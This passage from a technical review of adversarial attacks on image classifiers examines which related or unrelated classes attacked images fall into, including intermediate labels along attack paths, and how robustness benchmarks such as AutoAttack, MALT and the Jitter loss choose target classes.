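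The top five classes at the two strengths did not overlap. The texture each filter adds is a more likely cause than region size. Region size alone cannot explain the difference, because both filters were used against the same network, whose regions had not changed. The weaker filter's top five included window screen, spider web, harp and shopping basket, which all contain meshes or closely spaced lines. The smaller 3 by 3 filters resemble a standard filter that picks out edges and fine detail. Warnecke and Rieck do not explain the dominant labels, so the link to texture is a guess.

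Even under these attacks, some wrong labels are related to the source class. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues, universal perturbations caused many dog images to be classified as other breeds. Warnecke and Rieck also show a dog image classified as another breed, along with several images whose new labels were unrelated to the old ones.

Errors can also collect in one class without a shared perturbation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on attacked images to classify land cover. The images were hyperspectral, which means they record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for each point on the ground. On a dataset from Pavia, Italy, the networks mistook many classes for "meadows", especially "bare soil". On the Salinas dataset, the errors collected in "grapes untrained", a vineyard class. Attacks made both patterns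 stronger.

The same training on two sets of ordinary satellite photographs, EuroSAT and SAT-4, spread the errors more evenly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to strong correlations between neighbouring wavelength bands, which let a perturbation distort the whole spectrum. Class size may also contribute, because "meadows" and "grapes untrained" are the largest classes in their datasets and training can give a common class a larger constant b_j.

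### Networks with no labels in common

Researchers can also test a targeted image on a network that was not trained on the target class. The network must then output some other label, so the result shows directly whether the attack shifts predictions toward classes related to the target.

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues built 30 broad classes from ImageNet, each combining five original classes. In their first test, they trained two surrogate models on 15 of these classes and six victim models on the other 15. They recorded how the victims labeled clean pictures from the surrogates' classes. The victims often labeled lizards as snakes, for example. To make a victim predict snake, the researchers altered an unrelated picture, targeting the surrogates' lizard class.

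The table shows averages over the six victim models for an attack on features in several layers of the surrogate models. The last column gives the share of errors in which the victim predicted the attacker's target label.

| Surrogates' target | Label wanted from the victim | Victim wrong | Victim gave wanted label | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | Terrier or retriever | 75.4% | 69.2% | 92% |
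| Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 86% |
| Lizard | Snake | 69.8% | 56.5% | 81% |
| House cat | Big cat | 74.1% | 54.1% | 73% |
| Insect | Beetle | 68.0% | 32.0% | 47% |
| Spider | Beetle | 45.9% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Boat | Large vehicle | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4% |

If the errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, each label would get about 7% of them. The first five pairs are far above that. The attack targeting spaniels succeeded even though no victim model had a spaniel class, which is strong evidence that moving an image towards one class also moves it towards similar classes.

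The boat result was the opposite. The victim models often labelled clean boats as large vehicles, a related class, but they put attacked images in that class less often than if the predictions had been spread evenly. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match on clean images is not enough to make attacked images land in the matching class. This may be because the victim models classified boats using features, such as a large hull, that the attack did not reproduce.

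Success depended on the attack method and the starting image. For the same seven pairs, a cross-entropy attack on the surrogates' outputs produced the target label in only 1% to 14% of cases. When the target label was snake, the feature attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, using surrogates trained on ImageNet objects. The networks classified 59.5% of images aimed at "mountain tent" as "campsite" and 55.3% of those aimed at "four-poster" as "bedchamber". A hierarchy like WordNet groups classes by kind, so it places these objects far from the scenes. The attacks probably worked on these pairs because the object usually appears in the scene.

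### Attack conditions that favour related classes

The choice of target has the largest effect. Shamsabadi and colleagues compared ordinary BIM, which has no target class, with a version that targets the class given the lowest probability on the clean image. Both changed ResNet-50's label on every image. The new label was in the same group as the source class for 59.5% of images with ordinary BIM, but only 3.1% with the least-likely target.

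Some of that difference disappears when the images move to another network. The table gives the share of successful transfers that stayed in the source's group, calculated from the overall success rates and the rates of leaving the group:

| Surrogate and victim | No target | Least-likely target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 59% | 35% |
| ResNet-50 to AlexNet | 59% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 59% | 26% |
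| AlexNet to ResNet-18 | 58% | 44% |

A perturbation that moves an image to a distant target class on the surrogate often has a weaker effect on the victim. It can still lower the source class's probability enough for a class related to the source to take first place. This would also explain why so many of Ozbulak and colleagues' targeted images landed in classes near the source. The feature attack in the test without shared labels affected its victims more strongly, and most of its errors for the best pairs were classes related to the target.

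Classes related to the source class also receive more of the wrong predictions when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image. Universal patterns and trained filters add similar features to every photograph, so more wrong predictions go to the classes that match those features, regardless of the source class.

Attacks that stop at the nearest boundary are also more likely to land in a related class, but only slightly in the tests by Shamsabadi and colleagues. On ResNet-50, 64% of DeepFool's successes stayed in the original class's group, against 59.5% for BIM, which continues after the label changes. The difference between the two attacks looks larger in the scores of Mopuri and colleagues. Their threshold of 0.7 is stricter than membership in a broad group such as "devices", so their scores also count moves between distant members of the same group.

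An attacker can design the loss to avoid related classes. FilterFool, an attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, minimises the sum of the positive logits in the source's group minus the highest logit outside it. It also makes the altered image look as if it had been through an ordinary photo filter, so its perturbations are larger than those of BIM. On ResNet-50, the predicted class fell outside the source's group for at least 99.9% of images with each of the four filters tested.

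The choice of loss also affects the classes ranked below first. With one of these filters, FilterFool removed every member of the source's group from the ten most probable classes on 95% of images. The least-likely attack did so on only 58%, even though nearly all the predicted labels were outside the group.

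## Which classes appear on the way to the target

Before it succeeds, an attack from husky to container ship can produce images that the network labels malamute, fishing boat or something unrelated to either class. The claim that half-finished attacks drift towards related categories is about these intermediate images. Few researchers have recorded their labels, and those who have use "intermediate image" in two different senses.

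### Steps of the attack and fractions of the result

A researcher can run the network on the image produced at each step of PGD or a similar attack. Another way is to multiply the finished perturbation by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, add each version to the clean photograph, and run the network on the resulting series. Carlini and Wagner's straight line was a series of this kind.

The two series start and end at the same images but can differ everywhere in between. Suppose a finished perturbation has two parts. One lowers the husky logit by 4 and the malamute logit by 1, and the other raises the container ship logit by 7. With invented starting logits, the result is:

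| Image | Siberian husky | Malamute | Container ship | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 3 | −1 | Husky |
| Dog part only | 1 | 2 | −1 | Malamute |
| Both parts at half strength | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Husky |
| Finished | 1 | 2 | 6 | Container ship |

An attack that applied the dog part of the perturbation first would pass through malamute. Strengthening the finished perturbation evenly would not, because husky is the top class until 55% of full strength and container ship is the top class after that. If the clean malamute logit were 4, strengthening the perturbation evenly would pass through malamute, but an attack that applied the ship part first would go directly from husky to container ship.

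Real attacks follow a bent path because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* (2015) reports that moving along the first gradient for the same distance as many small steps did not produce the chosen label, though it often produced another wrong one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured the bending on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. He ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD on 3,000 images per network and compared each gradient with the next. The cosine between the gradients at the first step averaged 0.76 for a network trained to resist weaker attacks and 0.20, an angle of nearly 80 degrees, for one trained against stronger attacks.

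The two series also differ when an attack minimises the perturbation. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) followed targeted attacks on an unusual type of classifier, one that models what the images of each class look like. The attacks first crossed into the target's region, then shrank the perturbation while staying inside, apart from occasional exits lasting one step. Most steps of such an attack may therefore come after the target label appears. In the other series, nearly every image is intermediate, because the attack has shrunk the perturbation until it only just succeeds at full strength.

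According to the same work, flat diagrams of class regions can be misleading. In two dimensions, other classes can surround the target, so every route to it crosses one of them. With 1,000 classes in a space of many dimensions, practically every class lies at an edge, and an attack can reach it directly.

When a targeted attack takes large steps, a third class that leads only briefly can fall between two recorded images. Durgule's ordinarily trained network mostly failed right after the first PGD step, which was a quarter of the size limit. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that successful attacks often need fewer than ten iterations, although some images take thousands. Both results are for attacks that only have to leave the correct class, and targeted attacks usually take longer.

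### One perturbation for a whole class

*Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for drift through related classes. The attack computes a single perturbation that makes the classifier assign photographs of one source class to one target class. At each iteration, it applies the current perturbation to a random batch of source photographs and averages the gradients of the targeted cross-entropy loss. It smooths this average with running records of earlier gradients, rescales it so that the largest change to any colour value is 1, and updates the perturbation. It also uses photographs of other classes to discourage changes that would alter their labels.

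One experiment explored the regions between classes by attacking MobileNet-V2 with no limit on the perturbation's size. The classes were five from ImageNet, namely space shuttle, steam locomotive, airship, school bus and lifeboat. For each of the 20 ordered pairs, the attack ran on 965 training photographs of the source class until 95% of them received the target label.

During the attack, they repeatedly recorded the most common predicted label other than the source, and they call the resulting sequence of labels "max-label hopping". They show it for six of the 20 source-target pairs. Most of the intermediate labels were other means of transport, and the exceptions appeared when the target was school bus. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) reports the same experiment with the same numbers.

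They interpret the sequences as a sign that the regions of classes with similar meanings cluster together. They also measured how large the perturbation had become by the end. The table gives its average L2 size over three runs:

| Source | To space shuttle | To steam locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 |
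| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 |
| Lifeboat | 5,290 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – |

The perturbation needed to turn one class into another can differ a lot from the perturbation needed for the reverse. Turning airships into school buses took a perturbation of 3,930, while turning school buses into airships took 6,587, or 68% more. The source class affects the size of the perturbation much more than the target class does. For any one source, the hardest target needed at most 25% more than the easiest, whereas for any one target, the hardest source needed 49% to 108% more.

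Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the airship region is a compact blob, so its images move together towards other classes, whereas the school bus region is flat and spread out. They also use this to explain the odd labels on the way to school bus, since a spread-out region could attract many different intermediate labels.

However, the sizes are uncertain evidence of a region's shape. The unlimited version of the attack does nothing to keep the perturbation small, so it may be larger than necessary. Fourteen of the 20 average sizes exceed 4,500, the limit Akhtar and colleagues set in their other tests to keep changes hard to see. The largest average would change each colour value by about 19 if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image.

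Shared features may also explain the school bus sequences. When Akhtar and colleagues let the attack run without a limit, the perturbations came to contain repeated visual features of the target. A pattern of yellow blocks and rows of windows could raise the logits of many non-vehicle classes. This is a guess that the published experiment does not test.

### Vehicles at both ends

Akhtar and colleagues chose vehicles as both source and target to illustrate the clustering. This choice makes it impossible to tell whether the intermediate labels are related to the source or to the target. Between lifeboat and steam locomotive, a boat label would suggest that probability goes to classes related to the source, and a railway label would suggest classes related to the target. Either label would support the claim as they state it, because both are forms of transport.

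The transport labels probably did not appear by chance, since wheeled vehicles make up only 43 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But in the universal attacks, some classes collected wrong predictions under almost any shared perturbation. Without sequences from attacks that involve no vehicles, it is unknown how often transport labels would appear anyway.

Because the recording method leaves out the source label, the recorded label may come from a small minority of the photographs. Akhtar and colleagues also did not remove source photographs that the network misclassified from the start, so the first labels in a sequence may be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the attack.

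The sequence also combines results from many photographs, so no single photograph has to follow it. If some locomotive photographs are briefly classified as freight cars early in the run and others as buses later, the sequence shows freight car followed by bus, even if no photograph received both labels.

In tests that limited the size of the perturbation, Akhtar and colleagues also attacked ten randomly chosen pairs of classes, including lifeboat to white shark, scoreboard to freight car and rapeseed to butterfly. When no colour value could change by more than 15, MobileNet-V2 gave the target label to an average of 86.4% of unseen photographs. The intermediate labels for these pairs would have helped to distinguish classes related to the source from those related to the target, but the published sequences cover only the five vehicle classes.

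### From 1 to 8 by way of 4

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the labels and logits at each step of an attack on a single image. The image is a handwritten 1 from MNIST, a dataset of greyscale digits in ten classes, and the target is 8. For each pixel, the attack calculates whether brightening it would raise the target's output and lower the sum of all the other outputs. It then turns the most effective pixel fully white and repeats the calculation.

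| Step | Logit of 1 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 8 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 788 | −697 | −507 | 1 |
| 1 | 490 | −430 | −318 | 1 |
| 4 | 228 | −99 | −617 | 1 |
| 8 | 94 | −47 | −443 | 1 |
| 9 | −119 | −2 | −57 | 4 |
| 10 | −148 | −34 | −11 | 8 |

The reported probabilities show almost none of this. The digit 1 had a probability of 1 for the first eight steps, 4 had a probability of 1 at the ninth, and 8 reached 0.9933 at the tenth. But the white pixels had raised the logit of 4 by 650 before its probability changed, and the logit of 8, the target class, fell by about 300 between the first and fourth steps.

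The attack's rule allows such a detour because it uses the sum of the non-target outputs, so one of them can rise as long as the others fall by more. *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis* (2022) points out a similar gap in an attack designed only to rank one class above another. The attack does not control the remaining classes, so one of them can overtake both.

It is hard to say whether 4 is related to the source class, 1, or the target class, 8. When Wei and colleagues ran a one-step untargeted attack on 1,135 images of the digit 1, 52.4% became 8 and only 1.5% became 4, so 4 was not a common confusion for 1. Among images of 4, 57.1% became 8, but this is weak evidence that 4 especially resembles 8, because 8 was also the most common wrong label for 1, 5, 6 and 7.

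Wei and colleagues also show a series from an untargeted attack, in which they added one fixed noise pattern to a single image of a 1 at three strengths. The network still predicted 1 at 0.05, then 7 at 0.1 and 8 at 0.2. The attack did not target 8, so 7 was only the label the network gave at a lower strength. A different image of a 1, attacked by the same method at strength 0.2, kept its label.

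### Scores along curved directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied how logits change along directions that work for many images. For each class, they moved images of other classes to the boundary with that class and measured how strongly the boundary curved in every direction. Averaging over the images gave a set of shared directions. The boundary curved positively along some, negatively along others, and was nearly flat along most.

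They then added increasing amounts of the most positively curved direction to images, using four combinations of network and dataset. The median logit of the chosen class rose until it passed the highest logit of any other class, and the share of images that had moved into the class grew steadily. Subtracting the direction had much the same effect as adding it. On one CIFAR-10 network, a faint diamond-shaped striping changed the classification of a deer image to frog, and the same pattern worked on other images largely regardless of their content. Images that started in the class left it when moved along negatively curved directions.

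These smooth curves show that a perturbation can raise the target's logit steadily, without first building up another class. They do not rule out a third class leading along the way, because Jetley and colleagues plotted the target against whichever other class was strongest. That competitor can change from the source to a third class without any visible sign in the curve.

Some older maps of class regions include label names. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and coloured each point by its predicted label. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for three ResNets, even though the gradient came from VGG-16. The label therefore probably reflects something that networks learn from the same training images.

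Liu and colleagues found at most 21 different regions in any plane they mapped, so each plane was missing at least 97.9% of the labels. An attack that moves in an ordinary direction will pass through few classes other than the original and the target, and which ones depends on the photograph and the direction.

### Arbitrary classes in a row

An attacker can freely choose the labels a network gives on the way to the target, and they need not be related. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, took a small CIFAR-10 picture of an airplane and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. He looked for one perturbation P that would give a different chosen label at each of five strengths. The loss was the cross-entropy averaged over the picture plus P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P, each with its own target class.

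The attack found a perturbation that made the network predict classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555 at strengths 1 to 5. In the standard ImageNet numbering, these are a nematode worm, a kuvasz (a dog breed), a hamster, a tandem bicycle and a fire engine. The network also predicted each class over a range of strengths around the whole number where it appeared.

Fort produced a longer series from a picture that the network labelled as a container ship. Multiplying a single perturbation by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 gave classes 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. He also made a perturbation that kept the label constant across many strengths. Added to a picture of a merganser, a diving duck, it produced the label nematode at every multiple from 1 to 60. The label persisted to about 160, far beyond the strengths that the attack had been optimised for.

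These perturbations are larger than those in standard tests. The five-class example changes an image of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker has few values to change. At 224 by 224 the changes can be smaller, though Fort notes that they are still well above the usual limit of 8/255. Attacks held to that limit may therefore have less freedom.

A single perturbation can give about 100 images their chosen labels at once, which Fort attributes to the number of class regions around each image. If a random perturbation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one image its chosen label, it would have a 1 in 10^300 chance of doing so for all 100. He therefore estimates that each image is surrounded by at least 10^300 regions. He assumes that all classes are equally likely to appear in any region, so the estimate can't show whether some classes appear more often than others.

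In one of his comparisons, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack on many images at once than one trained with the correct labels. This may be because real relations between classes limit which combinations of labels an attacker can obtain, but learning shuffled labels also changes a network in many other ways.

Fort's series show only that an image can pass through unrelated labels on the way to the target. He wrote those labels into the loss, whereas an ordinary targeted attack specifies only the final class. Each series also increases the strength of a finished perturbation P, so it doesn't show which labels the images received during the search for P.

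### Trajectory studies since 2025

Recent work on attack trajectories has mostly measured things other than which classes appear along the way. Durgule recorded the full path of each attack and reported the loss, the alignment of gradients and the step at which the correct label first disappeared, but not the label that replaced it. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which proposes a way to detect adversarial images, defines a trajectory as the loss of one image across a series of intermediate models, not across the steps of an attack.

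The closest evidence comes from *Opportunistic Target Selection*, which examined which wrong class leads during untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks. SimBA, an attack that tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the correct class's probability, settled on the class ranked second on the clean image in every run. Square Attack, whose random patches disturb the image more, did so in 64% of runs. The leading wrong class usually emerged early, and switching to a targeted attack on it worked equally well at any point from the 5th to the 500th iteration.

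The untargeted attacks in the paper stop as soon as the network makes a wrong prediction. Until then the image is still in its original class's region, so any "class drift", which the paper describes as wandering across the regions of several classes, takes place among the classes ranked below first. The paper does not report whether the leading wrong classes were related to the correct one. Its results fit the pattern in final labels, where a class's high rank on the clean image was the best general predictor.

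### An experiment with unrelated pairs

Testing whether intermediate labels resemble the source, the target or neither requires unrelated source and target classes. One design would take ten groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds, wheeled vehicles, musical instruments and fruit, and run attacks from each group to every other. With 100 images for each of the 90 ordered pairs of groups, the experiment would need 9,000 attacks.

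Each group is then the source's group in nine pairs, the target's group in nine and absent from 72. The 72 pairs give a baseline for how often the group's classes appear. Suppose that 10% of intermediate labels are dogs when neither the source nor the target is a dog, 40% when the source is a dog and 15% when the target is. A dog source would then add 30 percentage points and a dog target only 5. Because each group is compared with itself, the result isn't skewed by ImageNet having ten times as many canines as felines.

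Every pair of source and target classes should count equally in the averages. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues weight source and target classes equally in their definition of targeted risk for a similar reason, to keep class frequency from distorting the result.

WordNet alone is not enough for choosing the groups. Filus and Cruz-Duarte point out that some of its branches are less detailed than others and that many distant pairs of classes receive exactly the same similarity value. A pair should also have dissimilar CLIP text embeddings and dissimilar class vectors in the attacked network.

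The attacks should take at least 50 small steps, and the program should save all 1,000 logits after each step. For 9,000 attacks of 50 steps, that is 450 million numbers, or about 1.8 gigabytes in 32-bit format. The experimenter would then apply each finished perturbation at 50 strengths and save those logits separately, which would show how often the series from the attack steps disagrees with the series from the scaled perturbation.

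An experimenter who has saved the logits can remove the network's effect on third classes from the calculation. At each step, they keep the measured source and target logits, reset every third class to its logit on the clean image, and apply the softmax. If malamute also ranks first in this reconstruction, its clean logit and the changes in the source and target logits are enough to explain the label. If it ranks first only in the real attack, the perturbation must have raised its logit.

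Repeating the attacks with the logit loss would measure how much the loss function affects which third classes gain probability. Matching third classes by class vector would separate the effect of meaning from that of appearance.

The possible results would have different explanations:

| Share of intermediate labels from a group, compared with its baseline | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher only when the group contains the source | Labels follow the source |
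| Higher only when the group contains the target | Labels follow the target |
| Higher in both cases | Labels follow both ends |
| About the same in all cases | Related classes have no special advantage |

It is also possible that few attacks produce a third label, since a third class can have the highest probability on a straight path from source to target only under a condition that is hard to meet. The saved logits would still show which third classes gained probability without becoming the top class.

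## What robustness tests should count and which targets they should try

Most robustness tests count changing a classifier's label from husky to malamute the same as changing it from husky to container ship. Untargeted attacks often end in classes that already ranked high on the clean image, so many of the successes these tests record are confusions between similar classes, such as husky and malamute. Researchers disagree about whether such errors should count.

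### Does a wrong breed count?

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another matters as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident, though they accept that the answer depends on context. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, also rates a wrong breed as having less impact than mistaking a person for a bird. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) studies attacks that generate an image from a written instruction. It rejects "tiger shark" as an unreasonable target when the instruction is "great white shark". Its own test requires the attack to evade broader labels from a taxonomy.

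Standard benchmarks, by contrast, count any wrong label. The argument is that a change too small for people to notice should not alter the label, so any flip shows the network is unstable at that image. The harm an error causes also depends on how the classifier is used, and a general benchmark is not tied to one use. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the harmless green snake and the deadly green mamba. WordNet groups both under snakes, but confusing them could endanger a hiker.

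An attack that ends in a similar class also doesn't show that distant classes are out of reach. On the undefended networks of Filus and Cruz-Duarte, PGD nearly always reached even the least similar target. If an untargeted attack on one of these networks stops at malamute, the result shows only which boundary the attack crossed first. To measure the worst possible damage, a test has to target the classes where a false prediction would do serious harm and record which of them the attack can reach.

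Someone then has to decide how serious each error is. Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, give the example of a home-care robot whose owner would forgive it for putting a place mat in the dishwasher, but not a phone. Setting such penalties by hand is impractical for ImageNet, which has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, so Abreu et al. use closeness in WordNet instead. They also count how many mistakes stay within the correct broad group.

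On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 such groups, these two measures of severity showed almost identical trends. Training on attacked images is meant to reduce the number of errors under attack, but the errors of a network trained this way were considerably more severe than an ordinary network's, even on heavily perturbed images. Part of the gap could be a selection effect, because a network that resists more attacks makes its remaining errors on different images.

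Abreu and colleagues made a network's mistakes milder by training it on attacks aimed at the five classes closest to the correct one, then training it normally for 100 epochs. They compared it with an ordinary network on 19 types of image corruption, such as blurring and contrast changes, at their strongest. For 15 of the 19, its mistakes stayed in the correct group more often than the ordinary network's. A benchmark that reports only accuracy under attack would not show this difference.

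### The least likely class

An early response to near-class errors was to change the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. They aimed instead at the class with the lowest probability on the clean image:

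y_LL = argmin_j p_j

For a well-trained network, this class is usually very different from the correct one, so the target for a dog image might be "airplane". The attack is essentially targeted PGD from the clean image, with steps of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the least-likely-class attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. The attack made the network misclassify most of them even at fairly small values of ε. But they measured whether the network still predicted the correct label, not whether it predicted the least likely class, so an image that ended up in a third class also lowered the accuracy.

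If an attack counts as a success only when the network predicts the target, a distant target makes the network look more robust. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu ran ten steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 with several targets per image. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with the easiest target, 88.1% with an average one and 57.1% with the hardest.

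An image withstands attack only if the attack fails for every wrong class. A test that targets only some of those classes can therefore overestimate robustness but never underestimate it, and the most useful targets are the easiest ones. Targeting the least likely class instead tests how far from the truth an attacker can push the prediction.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also object that nobody can easily explain why a particular class ranked last. The reason may be an object in the background or a wrong label in the training data. The last-ranked class changes between images and between networks, which makes results hard to compare.

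### AutoAttack's nine targets and MALT

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack, have no target. The other two, Auto-PGD with a margin loss and FAB, each aim at the nine most probable wrong classes. Trying all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would take far too long.

The most probable wrong class is not always the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, also consider how quickly the logits respond to changes in the image. With the gap written as a positive number, their score for class i is

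score_i = (z_s − z_i) / ‖∇z_s − ∇z_i‖

The numerator is the gap between the source logit and the logit of class i. The denominator is the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients, which is the fastest rate at which a pixel change can close that gap. In a linear classifier, the score is exactly the L2 distance to the boundary with class i, so the class with the lowest score is the easiest target.

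Invented numbers for a husky photograph show how the two rankings can differ:

| Class | Logit gap | Fastest closing rate | Score | Rank by probability | Rank by MALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Eskimo dog | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dogsled | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 |

This kind of reversal is plausible because huskies and malamutes share features, so their logits tend to move together and the gap between them closes slowly. The dogsled logit starts further below the husky's but can move more independently of it.

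MALT calculates the score for the 100 most probable wrong classes and runs Auto-PGD on the nine with the lowest scores. Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on nine networks trained to resist attack. The table gives the accuracy that five of them kept:

| Network | Dataset | Under AutoAttack | Under MALT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.90% | 59.84% | 5.2 times |
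| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.88% | 58.82% | 5.2 times |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 56.56% | 56.54% | 5.0 times |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 3.4 times |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 3.4 times |

MALT fooled the networks on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. The difference in accuracy is tiny, since 0.06 percentage points on the 5,000 ImageNet test images is three images. Some of MALT's successes came from targeting classes that AutoAttack never tries, including one ranked 18th and one 52nd on the clean image. Scoring all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not change the result for Swin-L.

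MALT's main benefit is speed. On an image that resists every attack, it uses 1,900 forward or backward passes through the network, while AutoAttack uses 9,727. The small difference in accuracy also suggests that, on these networks, when an attack can succeed with some target class, it can nearly always succeed with one of the nine most probable classes.

The score relies on the network being roughly linear between the photograph and the adversarial image. Melamed and colleagues checked this by dividing perturbations into 100 equal parts and comparing the real logits with a linear prediction. The two were close for most examples, but less so for an image that AutoAttack had failed on. The score is also derived for L2 distance, whereas the tests use L∞ limits. For those, the exact formula for a linear classifier divides by the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

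### The Jitter loss

Another way to cover more targets is to let an untargeted attack wander among them. Schwinn and colleagues, who had found that attacks on CIFAR-10 kept producing the same few confusions, built this into their Jitter loss. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Divide the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiply them by 10 and apply the softmax. The overall size of the network's logits then no longer matters.
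2. Add Gaussian noise to each of the resulting probabilities.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between these noisy values and the ideal answer, which is one for the correct class and zero for the rest. The attack changes the pixels to increase this distance.
4. Once the network is wrong, divide the distance by the size of the perturbation, so that the attack also looks for a smaller change. Keep a new perturbation only if it still fools the network.

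The Euclidean distance depends on the probabilities of all the classes, and it is largest when a single wrong class has all the probability. On CIFAR-10 the distance is then 1.41, compared with 1.05 if the nine wrong classes share the probability equally. The noise changes how hard each step pushes each wrong class, so the attack is less likely to end at the same wrong class every time. Noise would have no effect with cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's probability.

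The largest improvement was on a network by Jin and Rinard. Its accuracy was 21.33% under the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the margin loss that AutoAttack uses, and 7.54% under Jitter. Schwinn and colleagues also added the parts of the loss one at a time:

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance with rescaled logits | 18.13% |
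| The same with noise (Jitter) | 7.54% |

Noise therefore accounts for 10.6 points of the 13.8-point gap between the DLR loss and Jitter. Rescaling made the biggest difference compared with ordinary cross-entropy, because this network's logits are all close to zero and its probabilities barely change from step to step. Even 7.54% overestimated the network's robustness. With five restarts of 200 steps each, accuracy fell to 12.43% under the DLR loss and 1.03% under Jitter.

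Jitter was the strongest of four losses on all 19 networks, but on 16 of them it beat the next best by at most one percentage point. On the network where the margin loss missed many combinations of classes, it never changed the label of a car or a truck.

Jitter's perturbations also take a less direct route to the decision boundary. When the team scaled up the finished perturbations evenly, the average image crossed the boundary at 63% of full strength for Jitter and 42% for cross-entropy. The team attributes this to exploration, because noise lets the attack find directions that look poor at first. Shrinking the perturbation after it succeeds would also move the crossing closer to full strength, so exploration may explain only part of the difference.

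### Targets from language models

Filus and Cruz-Duarte used WordNet, CLIP, BERT and TinyLLAMA to list the most and least similar class to each ImageNet class, so that the targets stay the same for every network. For CLIP, BERT and TinyLLAMA, similarity is the cosine between the encodings of the two class names.

They recorded the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose label changed at all, and the target success rate, which is the share that received the target label. The table averages each over five attacks and three networks, with the most similar target first and the least similar second:

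| Source of similarity | Fooling rate | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 83.4% / 79.7% | 55.6% / 43.8% |
| CLIP | 83.0% / 77.5% | 55.3% / 39.2% |
| BERT | 80.5% / 78.4% | 47.7% / 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 79.6% / 77.9% | 45.9% / 39.9% |

The choice of target has little effect on whether the label changes, but it clearly affects whether the attack produces the target label. These averages combine attacks with very different results. Single-step FGSM changed the label on 87% to 95% of images, but it produced the target label on only 4% to 27% when the target was the most similar class and on at most 4% when it was the least similar. Most of its images therefore ended in a third class. A test that reports only the fooling rate would count all of these as successes, and one that reports only target success would make the networks look almost immune.

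CLIP was the best at finding hard targets and WordNet the worst, probably because WordNet gives many distant classes the same similarity value. Fixed lists make different networks easier to compare, but they don't replace a search for each image's weakest point.

A network's ranking of the classes on the clean image predicts how hard a target is to reach better than the target's closeness in meaning to the correct class. Zhang and Wu attacked ResNet-50 with sets of five targets and a small computing budget. When they chose targets by meaning, an extended Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 80% of images for the classes closest to the correct one and 27.1% for the furthest. When they chose targets by probability on the clean image, it succeeded on 93% for the highest-ranked classes and 13.4% for the lowest. With a large budget, every version succeeded on every image.

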